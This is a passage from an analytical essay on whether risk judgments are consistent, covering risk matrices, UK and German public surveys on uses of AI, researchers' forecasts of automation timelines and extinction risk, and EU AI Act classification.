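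Paleka and his co-authors found that more consistent AI forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This makes consistency checks useful for questions that nobody can settle for years, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong. The person in the earlier example who was 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS would pass a consistency check.

If an organisation writes its assessment rules as a program, a computer can check every possible case. Huang and colleagues used this method to test whether stronger security controls could ever make an attack look easier. For each of 54 kinds of attack, a program searched all possible scores and found no case where they did. The proof covers only what happens after people have entered the scores, and the two assessors gave different scores in 40% of cases.

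### Comparing decisions across an institution

Governments can be inconsistent even if each official is consistent, because different agencies deal with different risks. One way to compare their decisions is to calculate each measure's cost per year of life saved. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected such estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

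At these medians, the money that saves one life-year through toxin control would save almost 150 through medicine. That is a strong reason to suspect inconsistency, but it isn't proof. Controls on toxins may also protect wildlife or prevent illnesses that don't kill, and people may care more about risks that others impose on them. The gap also depends on how analysts count future benefits. If they discount them by 5% a year, a life-year saved 30 years from now counts for only 0.23 of one saved today, so preventing a slow-acting cancer looks about four times as expensive as preventing an immediate death. That difference might be warranted, but it would explain only a small part of the 150-fold gap.

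The same comparison would be difficult for AI. People unfairly rejected by a hiring screen lose jobs and income but seldom their lives, so a rule to prevent such rejections would look like a waste of money when judged by cost per life-year. For the grid controller, analysts could estimate how many deaths a blackout would cause, but they have no long record to show how many blackouts a rule would prevent. Their estimate of the cost per life-year would therefore mostly reflect their assumptions.

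Many organisations instead use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a company might score likelihood from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points and severity from 1 to 5 in steps of £20 million of harm, then multiply the two scores.

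| | Chance in a year | Harm | Expected harm | Scores | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screen | 39% | £39 million | £15.2 million | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Grid controller | 21% | £41 million | £8.6 million | 2 × 3 | 6 |

The matrix ranks the grid controller as the greater risk, although its expected harm is little more than half that of the hiring screen. The error arises because chances of 21% and 39% fall in the same category, while harms of £39 million and £41 million fall in different ones. No assessor has made a mistake, and a noise audit would not detect the error, because everyone who used the matrix correctly would get the same ratings.

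Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a simpler matrix rates a risk "low" if its likelihood and severity are both in the lower half of the scale, and "medium" if only one of them is. A hazard with a 60% chance of causing 15% of the maximum harm is rated medium, and its expected harm is 9% of the maximum. A hazard with a 40% chance of causing 35% of the maximum harm is rated low, although its expected harm is higher, at 14%. AI systems may well follow this pattern, since a shop's chatbot can make small mistakes every day, while a system controlling a power grid might fail badly once in many years.

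A matrix also depends on assessors judging likelihood and severity separately. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues apparently did not, because their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.914. If assessors base both scores on a general feeling of danger, multiplying them counts that feeling twice. Organisations can avoid the ranking errors by multiplying numerical estimates of probability and harm, but they will still need evidence that assessors judged the two separately.

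## How the public judges AI in different settings

Many people who welcome AI in one setting worry about it in another. The clearest evidence is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, because all 3,513 participants judged the same eight uses. The participants were UK residents from a randomly selected panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Participants rated how beneficial they thought each use was and, separately, how much it concerned them.

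| Use of AI | See it as beneficial | Are concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose language models | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

The other two uses were assessing the risk of cancer from a scan, which 86% saw as beneficial, and predicting whether someone will repay a loan. The researchers also subtracted each person's level of concern from the level of benefit that person saw. The average difference was highest for cancer scans (1.34) and positive for facial recognition, language models and loans, but negative for the other four uses. A single question about AI would not show this spread. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 29% of people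 were positive when asked about AI in general.

Two of the survey's comparisons come close to putting the same system in different settings. Language models had an average net benefit of 0.38 and mental health chatbots −0.56, although a mental health chatbot may run on a language model, and the researchers warn that participants may not have realised this. In the other comparison, about 67% of participants had used a language model to search for answers or were open to doing so, compared with 53% for help with job applications. These figures measure willingness to use a model rather than perceived risk, but participants clearly had the same kind of model in mind for both tasks.

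### Seventy-one statements about the future

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, covered far more uses in less depth. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do or be in ten years' time, and 1,100 people in Germany each rated a random 15 of them. Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they felt positive or negative about it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. These are some of the averages:

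| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 58.0 | −29.7 |
| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | −29.4 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 42.1 | −13.4 |
| drives cars independently | 36.1 | 22.3 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 |
| helps me with my tasks | 2.3 | 29.4 |
| keeps elderly people in care company by talking to them | −5.9 | 25.9 |

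Participants rated AI that makes hiring decisions as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. This order makes no sense if "risk" means only how bad the event would be, but it may be reasonable if "risk" also includes how likely the event is, because participants expected AI to make hiring decisions and did not expect it to destroy humanity. However, they gave AI that administers justice one of the highest risk ratings (64.6), even though they thought it unlikely. Across the 71 statements, average risk was not significantly related to average likelihood. Participants probably meant different things by "risk", or changed what they meant between statements.

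The two surveys also found opposite attitudes to AI in lending and driving. In Britain, people saw more benefit than concern in AI that assesses loans, and more concern than benefit in driverless cars. In Germany, people felt slightly positive about AI that drives and clearly negative about AI that decides on loans. The surveys differed in wording as well as in country and date. The British survey described a system that estimates how likely someone is to repay, while the German statement described AI making the decision. If the wording explains the different results, people were reacting to how much authority the system has as well as to its purpose.

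### What the averages hide

Average ratings can look identical in populations that think about AI in quite different ways. Here are invented ratings of concern, from 0 to 10, in three groups of people:

| | Cancer scan | Hiring screen | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: everyone | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Group 2: one half | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group 2: other half | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Group 3: one half | 1 | 5 | 9 |
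| Group 3: other half | 7 | 5 | 3 |

All three groups give the uses average ratings of 4, 5 and 6. In Group 1, people agree about everything. In Group 2, people rank the uses alike, but half of them are warier of all AI (level noise, in the terms of a noise audit). In Group 3, nobody is warier overall, but half the people rank the uses in the opposite order to the other half (pattern noise). A regulator could reassure the wary half of Group 2 with rules for AI as a whole, but the two halves of Group 3 want protection from different uses.

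Researchers rarely look for groups of people with different combinations of worries about AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticises earlier surveys for almost always relating one attitude at a time to characteristics such as age, which cannot reveal these groups.

Analysts could use the British survey to distinguish all three groups, because every participant judged every use and the full dataset is public. They could separate general wariness from differences in ranking, just as they would separate level noise from pattern noise, but the published report doesn't do this. Participants also answered each question only once, so some apparent differences in ranking may come from careless answers.

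Each person in the German survey rated 15 statements drawn at random from 71. This makes the survey good for detecting general wariness but poor for comparing one person's ranking with another's, because two people will have only about three statements in common. General wariness varied between people, and older people saw more risk, but age and gender together accounted for only 4% of the variation in people's average risk ratings. Adding how ready people felt to use technology and AI raised this to 6%.

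The British report splits some answers by ethnicity, and these suggest that some groups may rank AI uses differently. Among the public as a whole, more people were concerned about robotic care assistants (58%) than about facial recognition (39%). Among Asian people, the figures were 49% and 52% respectively. With 433 Asian participants, that three-point gap could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the public's 19-point gap in the other direction is absent. Politics seems to matter less, at least for one use. According to NatCen, the research centre that ran the panel, 52% of left-wing and 50% of right-wing people saw faster support as a key benefit of mental health chatbots.

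People's views of different uses of AI have tended to move in the same direction over time, which suggests that they have something in common. Between the British surveys of 2022/23 and 2024/25, concern rose for all six uses that appeared in both, including from 44% to 59% for welfare assessments. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that average acceptance fell for five of seven uses between two waves of a survey. Across all seven, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%.

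ChatGPT became famous between these surveys, but it doesn't assess welfare claims or drive cars. If its arrival made people warier of using AI for either, they may have been revising a single mental model of AI. Alternatively, they may have become warier after reading bad news about each use separately. The British researchers surveyed different people each time and changed how they chose the sample, so they treat the comparison as indicative only.

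### Why risk and benefit move in opposite directions

In both surveys, people tended to see less benefit in the uses that worried them more. In the German survey, the correlation between the average risk and benefit ratings of the 71 statements was −0.52. When Brauner and colleagues instead averaged each person's ratings and compared people, the correlation was −0.64. They regard this as a cognitive bias in which people play down the benefits of whatever they think is risky.

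Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, gave the best-known account of such a bias. They proposed that people use a shortcut, the affect heuristic, in which they consult their overall feeling that a technology is good or bad (their "affect") instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. If they like nuclear power, they will judge it both safer and more useful than if they dislike it.

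If the theory is right, people should rely on their feelings more when they have less time to think. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Half the students had about five seconds per rating, and the rest could take as long as they liked. Within each student's ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The difference was clearer when the correlation was calculated across students for each item, averaging −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

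In a second experiment, American students rated three technologies, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. After students read about the good safety record of nuclear power, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. In the 331 individual cases where a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as the theory predicted only 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated the main finding.

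These experiments make it likely that feelings also influence judgements of AI, but the correlations in AI surveys add little support because they have several other explanations. Finucane and colleagues thought the negative link between perceived risk and benefit was a bias because they expected real risks and benefits to rise together, since people usually ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless. But nobody has yet had the chance to abandon most of the future uses in the German survey. Some of the survey's statements, such as AI leading to loneliness, describe only a harm, so it is correct to rate them as high in risk and low in benefit.

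Such statements account for only part of the correlation. Across 28 statements that describe a job AI might do, such as teaching students or running companies, the published averages correlate at about −0.54, though the exact figure depends on which statements count as jobs. But a negative link can be reasonable for jobs as well, because unreliable systems are both more dangerous and less useful. Someone who thinks AI is bad at diagnosing illness should give that use a high risk rating and a low benefit rating, whatever they feel about it.

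People may also allow for a use's benefits when asked to rate only its risk. Finucane and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain earlier results and that their experiments did not rule out such deliberate reasoning. A questionnaire's layout can also create a negative link between ratings of risk and usefulness. Brauner and colleagues list their scales as running from low-risk to high-risk and from useful to useless. If participants saw them in that order, anyone who habitually ticked towards the left would have rated everything safe and useful, and anyone who ticked towards the right, risky and useless.

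Some of the results are hard to explain by a single feeling about AI. In Britain, concern rose while perceptions of benefit stayed about the same. If people had come to dislike AI more, they should also have seen less benefit in it. People with few digital skills were much less likely than the public as a whole to see language models as beneficial (41% against 63%), but they were also less likely to be concerned about them (38% against 47%). They may have had weaker views. In Germany, people rated AI that is more intelligent than humans as both riskier and more useful than the average statement they rated.

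A better test would give people a fact that is relevant to one rating but not the other. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that a hiring screen costs an employer half as much as its rivals, then ask everyone how often it rejects qualified applicants. If the lower price made people expect fewer wrong rejections, the most likely explanation would be a general feeling about the system.

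### Changing the system but not its use

The comparisons so far don't show how people's views would change if a more capable system took over the same job. That requires varying the system while keeping its use fixed. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did something like this with 270 American Reddit users. Participants saw an AI assistant built into the site that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Those who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more. The displays had no other significant effect on people's judgements after correction for testing six outcomes.

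Participants who *thought* the assistant could do more did tend to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent tended to trust it more. Without the experiment, one might have concluded from these correlations that adding functions increases trust.

Mao and colleagues measured trust, not perceived risk. Having three functions is also a weak sign of capability, because all three may be easy. Their result doesn't show whether people would worry more about an assistant that could find flaws in the site's security.

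Some evidence suggests that people care about how much autonomy an AI system has. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024), some respondents preferred systems that make recommendations over systems that act on a person's behalf, because a human would still be involved. The German averages fit this, since people rated AI that decides on treatments as much riskier than AI that makes diagnoses. But treatment and diagnosis are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

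A stronger experiment would vary the setting, the system's accuracy and its autonomy independently. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used a partly similar design to study acceptability, asking 200 American adults about 12 scenarios that varied both the context and the type of agent. A study of risk could ask participants to judge a hiring system that wrongly rejects either 10% or 2% of qualified applicants, and that either advises a recruiter or rejects people by itself. They could then judge a grid controller with the same error rates and levels of autonomy.

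The answers would show whether people take accuracy into account or mainly care that a human is involved. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs. The less accurate screen wrongly rejects 100 of them, and a recruiter who catches half of these errors leaves 50 wrongly rejected. The more accurate screen, working alone, wrongly rejects 20. Someone may have a good reason to feel safer with the first arrangement, such as wanting a person to be accountable, but it wrongly rejects 30 more people.

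### Which differences are warranted

Some differences between settings are easy to justify because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. A government that wrongly refuses someone welfare can pay them later, although they may go hungry in the meantime. Nobody can undo a fatal car crash, and a passenger may have no time to intervene. It therefore makes sense for more people to worry about driverless cars (75%) than about welfare assessments (59%). People also say they care about being able to undo mistakes. In the British survey, 65% said a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI.

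Human review can justify judging cancer scans and mental health chatbots differently, even though lives may be at stake in both. A doctor can examine the scan and order another test before anyone operates, whereas a chatbot's advice goes straight to a person who may be in crisis. Review helps only if the doctor actually checks the AI's result, and 64% of people worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the technology. Similar shares, between 57% and 60%, worried about overreliance on AI in policing, welfare and lending, so this concern can't explain why people view the four uses so differently.

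Some respondents in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* trusted a system more because it felt more human. A friendly tone can make a system feel human, but it doesn't catch mistakes, so it can't justify a lower risk rating the way having a human reviewer can.

The strong support for facial recognition is harder to justify. If a system wrongly matches one face in 1,000 and scans 50,000 passers-by, it will flag about 50 innocent people. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the police do next. Among the public, 54% were concerned about false accusations. Higher concern among Black (57%) and Asian (52%) people may well be warranted, because the same system can pose different risks to different people. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research which found that facial recognition classified white men's faces more accurately than darker-skinned women's.

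Stakes alone also don't explain why Germans rated AI that makes hiring decisions (58.0) as riskier than AI that drives cars (36.1), since a car crash can do more harm than a rejected job application. Participants might have thought that unfair rejections would be far more common than crashes, or that AI would drive better than people do. Ratings on a scale can't show whether they had either reason in mind, but answers to open questions could. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked 488 people in Germany open questions about the risks and benefits of generative AI for legal advice and for mediation, after they had read about a dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

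People also judge AI by who is using it. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found in 2025/26 that 75% of adults were comfortable with the public sector using data to find patterns and trends, but only 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. The gap almost disappeared when the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services (79% and 77%). The questions were about data rather than AI, but the answers suggest that distrust of businesses depends on why people think they are using the data.

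In *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), users of an AI app for birdwatchers trusted the developers' motives because they thought well of the birdwatching community. Some found voice assistants "creepy" but were less worried about the app, although it might collect their location. A good reputation is some evidence that the developers won't misuse the data, so it justifies a little less worry, but the data would be just as revealing if somebody stole it.

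## Whether experts' forecasts of AI risk agree with one another

A risk score on a scale from −100 to +100 can mean different things to different people. Experts usually give their AI forecasts as dates and probabilities, so conflicts between their answers are easier to spot. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) is the latest of four surveys in which Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people and how badly this could go.

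Grace's team often randomly assigned participants to different versions of a question. The groups should hold much the same beliefs, so any large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. But this design rarely shows how one person would answer both versions. If no group of consistent people could give both sets of answers, some participants either would contradict themselves if asked both versions or understood the words in a way nobody intended.

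### Every task and every occupation

In 2023, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's name for this is "high-level machine intelligence". A further 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

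| Survey | Participants | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published this edition of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, from about 10% of the people it invited. Its authors think the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

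In all four surveys, the date by which machines can do every occupation is much later than the date by which they can do every task, when it should be the same or earlier. An occupation such as running a hospital is itself a large task, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. For any given year, the chance that machines can do every occupation should therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do every task.

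Slow adoption can't explain this, because participants were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would do it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations, and suspects they chose not to think about it too hard. Grace and her co-authors say they don't know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Participants asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

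The assumption about disruption can explain only part of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the average chance of automating every occupation reached 20% only in 2051. The average chance for every task had already passed 50% by then. Suppose one person held both of these views, and let *N* be their probability that science continues without major disruption. Then

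20% ≥ *N* × 50%

so *N* is at most 40%. This person would have to expect, with a probability of at least 60%, a war or other disaster bad enough to disrupt science within three decades. Few AI researchers are likely to believe that.

A simpler explanation is that many people think of a "task" as a small, well-defined piece of work, such as translating a page, and of an occupation as also including deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for it. Someone who reads the words this way can consistently expect occupations to be automated later than tasks, but is not answering the question about *every* task. The gap between the two forecasts may widen further if they think of an occupation that would be hard to automate.

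Another set of answers slightly supports the earlier date. Participants estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with the forecasts of 24 years for tasks and 93 years for occupations. However, reaching human level in one area is much easier than automating everything.

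Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 50% chance of automation by 2073. He is only moderately confident that this is an improvement, and the two sets of answers can't both be right if the questions mean what they appear to mean. But he also found that others have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, which makes researchers seem more certain of early automation than they are.

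### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half the participants in 2023 named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half received fixed years and gave probabilities. These are the median answers that Adamczewski found:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
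| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

For tasks, people who were given fixed years placed both a 10% and a 50% chance twice as far in the future as people who named the years themselves. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they fitted a curve to each person's answers, with a 50% chance after 34 years for people given fixed years and after 17 years for people who named them. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, participants who were given fixed years also made later forecasts.

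These medians conflict even though they come from different people. Anyone who thinks the chance will reach 50% within 20 years must give at least 50% when asked about 20 years from now. About half of the people who named years answered 20 or less, so about half of those who were given fixed years should have answered at least 50% for that date. The median should therefore have been about 50%, but it was 30%.

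Participants may have treated the numbers in the question as hints. Someone who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 years could assume that 40 years is a normal answer. The format also affects sceptics' answers. A person who doubts that machines will ever do every task can write 0% when asked for the chance by each year, but has to invent a date when asked when the chance will reach 90%. Some gave extremely distant dates, which pushed the mean answer to over 450,000 years. Neither explanation shows which format produces answers closer to what people believe.

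The question format does not explain the gap between tasks and occupations. People estimated the chance within 20 years for both, and the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

In 2023 all participants were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant was then asked one of three more direct questions.

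| Chance of … | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| an extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| the same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| the same from any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the median forecast was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. This is weak evidence that participants broke the rules of probability, because the difference depends on very few people. Participants tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. For loss of control, 51% did so, compared with 47% for AI in general, and with samples of this size a gap of four points could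 easily be due to chance. Answers were lower when the question added a limit of 100 years, as they should be.

The latest edition should be read with the same caution. Portfolio reports that the median for AI in general doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, replying to critics, treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair as a claim about the typical researcher, who gives at least 5% whichever way the question is asked. But individual answers conflict more than the medians suggest. If the 1,321 people asked about AI in general resembled the other participants, only about 38% of them gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, while 47% gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment. At least 9% of them would then have put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more and extremely bad outcomes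 below 10%.

Some experts gave a higher probability to human extinction or permanent loss of power than to an extremely bad outcome. These answers come closest in the surveys to experts contradicting themselves, since the question about outcomes gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad one. Some of these experts may think that humans could permanently lose power without the outcome being extremely bad. The outcome question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but this is a less plausible explanation, because it would account for the difference only if they thought AI was more dangerous when it never reached that level. The layout may also matter, because dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for the last one than writing a single number in a box.

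Other answers are consistent even though they look odd. Of the 68% of participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone can expect a good result and also see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Portfolio also mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about false information, which AI is already helping to spread.

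### What a headline figure leaves out

Many forecasts that seem to conflict no longer do once the events are described in full. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, members of the institute's panel predicted when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median *superforecaster*, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected it in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037.

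The forecast that AI will do a full day's work by 2030 doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts date of 2042, because the two concern different milestones. The 2030 forecast covers only software, requires the model to succeed only 80% of the time, and leaves a 50% chance that the date will be later. A headline that gave only the forecast's date and the phrase "a full day's work" would omit these conditions. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and the failures were independent, the model would complete all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The 2042 date is for machines that can do every kind of task better and more cheaply than people.

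A forecast date also depends on the conditions it assumes. The 2023 forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Suppose someone accepts that forecast but thinks a disruption is 20% likely and would delay the machines beyond 2047. Their overall probability for 2047 is then 40% (0.8 × 50%), so they would have to give a later date without the condition, even though their beliefs are the same.

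In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers considered machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This is an easier milestone than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, so the results are not directly comparable. The researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, against 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but they were judging the effects of a less capable technology.

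Headlines sometimes present one kind of forecast as another. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but later corrected this, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 23% was the experts' forecast of the share of panel members who would say that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that most of the others will choose one slower scenario, thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of being the panel's first choice.

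The word "catastrophe" can also cover very different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 out of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. It also mentions an earlier estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century. The MIT study counted as a catastrophe any event that caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The two figures are therefore compatible, since a cyberattack could meet this definition by causing over $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

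The 18 figures would be a good test of whether a single expert's views are consistent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all described much the same event, the chance could be little more than 10%. An expert who accepts all 18 figures but thinks a catastrophe is unlikely needs to explain how the risks overlap.

Forecasts can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event answered almost the same extinction question as the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The Harvard respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Their question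 also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank box, but these changes seem unlikely to explain most of a tenfold difference.

### Experts who disagree with each other

One expert can put the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 60% without either holding inconsistent beliefs, though the two estimates can't both be close to the truth.

Participants in the AI Impacts data disagree widely. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of participants gave automation by 2048 a 1% to 60% chance. He found that one large group put the chance of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 near 0% and another put it near 100%, so an average of about 50% would match hardly anyone's forecast in either group.

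Experts disagree even when they are given the same definition of the risk. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to make an estimate. The third group may be the most consistent, but a survey that reports only numbers would leave them out.

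The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic comparison in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Grace and colleagues list the participants as 88 superforecasters, 59 experts in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts in existential risk generally. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for the general experts. The uncertainty ranges around the first two medians, 0.10–0.75% and 0.49–10%, overlap slightly, so the true gap between these two groups could be much smaller than eightfold.

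In 2026, experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely on a nearer-term and better-defined question: how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Some of the spread in individual forecasts may be warranted, because the research organisation METR added a new model to its measurements shortly before the survey closed, and people who answered earlier had not seen the result.

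### Percentages and odds

The answer format had its largest effect when the institute surveyed members of the public in connection with the tournament. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. When people answered in odds of the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the median in odds was 1 in 30 million.

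The two answers in odds obey the rules of probability, since they put extinction from AI as less likely than extinction from any cause. A consistency check that used only one format would therefore have found nothing wrong. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of odds, because people who used them also saw examples, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. Such examples may pull answers towards very small numbers, just as percentages may pull them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99.

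One reply is that these people had coherent beliefs but lacked a good way to express them. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely but possible" might answer 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, because few people ever have a reason to write 0.00001%. If shown the odds of dying from lightning for comparison, the same person might answer one in several million. They have not changed their mind, and may never have had a number in mind.

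This reply is plausible. If it is right, people should rank risks in the same order whichever format they use. If they put a pandemic above AI in percentages but below it in odds, their beliefs would seem unstable. Researchers could also show people their answer converted into the other format and ask which version they accept. Someone who wrote 5% but agrees at once that 1 in 15 million is closer to what they meant had trouble with the format. Accepting both figures would suggest that the person's beliefs about the risk are inconsistent.

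Even if the tool is at fault, nobody can use the answers as they stand. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A belief vague enough to fit both numbers doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention.

Doubts about small numbers also affect how analysts should combine forecasts. Adamczewski gives the example of two experts who answer 1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.5%, and it barely changes, to 5.05%, if the first expert says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Using it makes sense if the first expert can tell 0.1% from 1%. If the expert merely means "very unlikely" in both cases, the choice between the two numbers is arbitrary, but it still changes the combined forecast threefold.

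Experts may handle small probabilities better than the public does, so a result about the public can't show how far experts' estimates would move. The reply is also little help with the AI Impacts forecasts about tasks, because the conflicting answers there were 30% and 50%, which anyone can easily express as percentages.

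## How the EU AI Act classifies the same system in different uses

The EU's AI Act puts the same AI model in different risk classes depending on its use. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep records and make human oversight possible. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, quotes an estimate that complying would cost a firm with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year.

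The EU AI Act is designed to classify the same system differently in different uses. But if people disagree about the class of a single use, a company's duties may depend on who assesses its system.

### From scope to transparency duties

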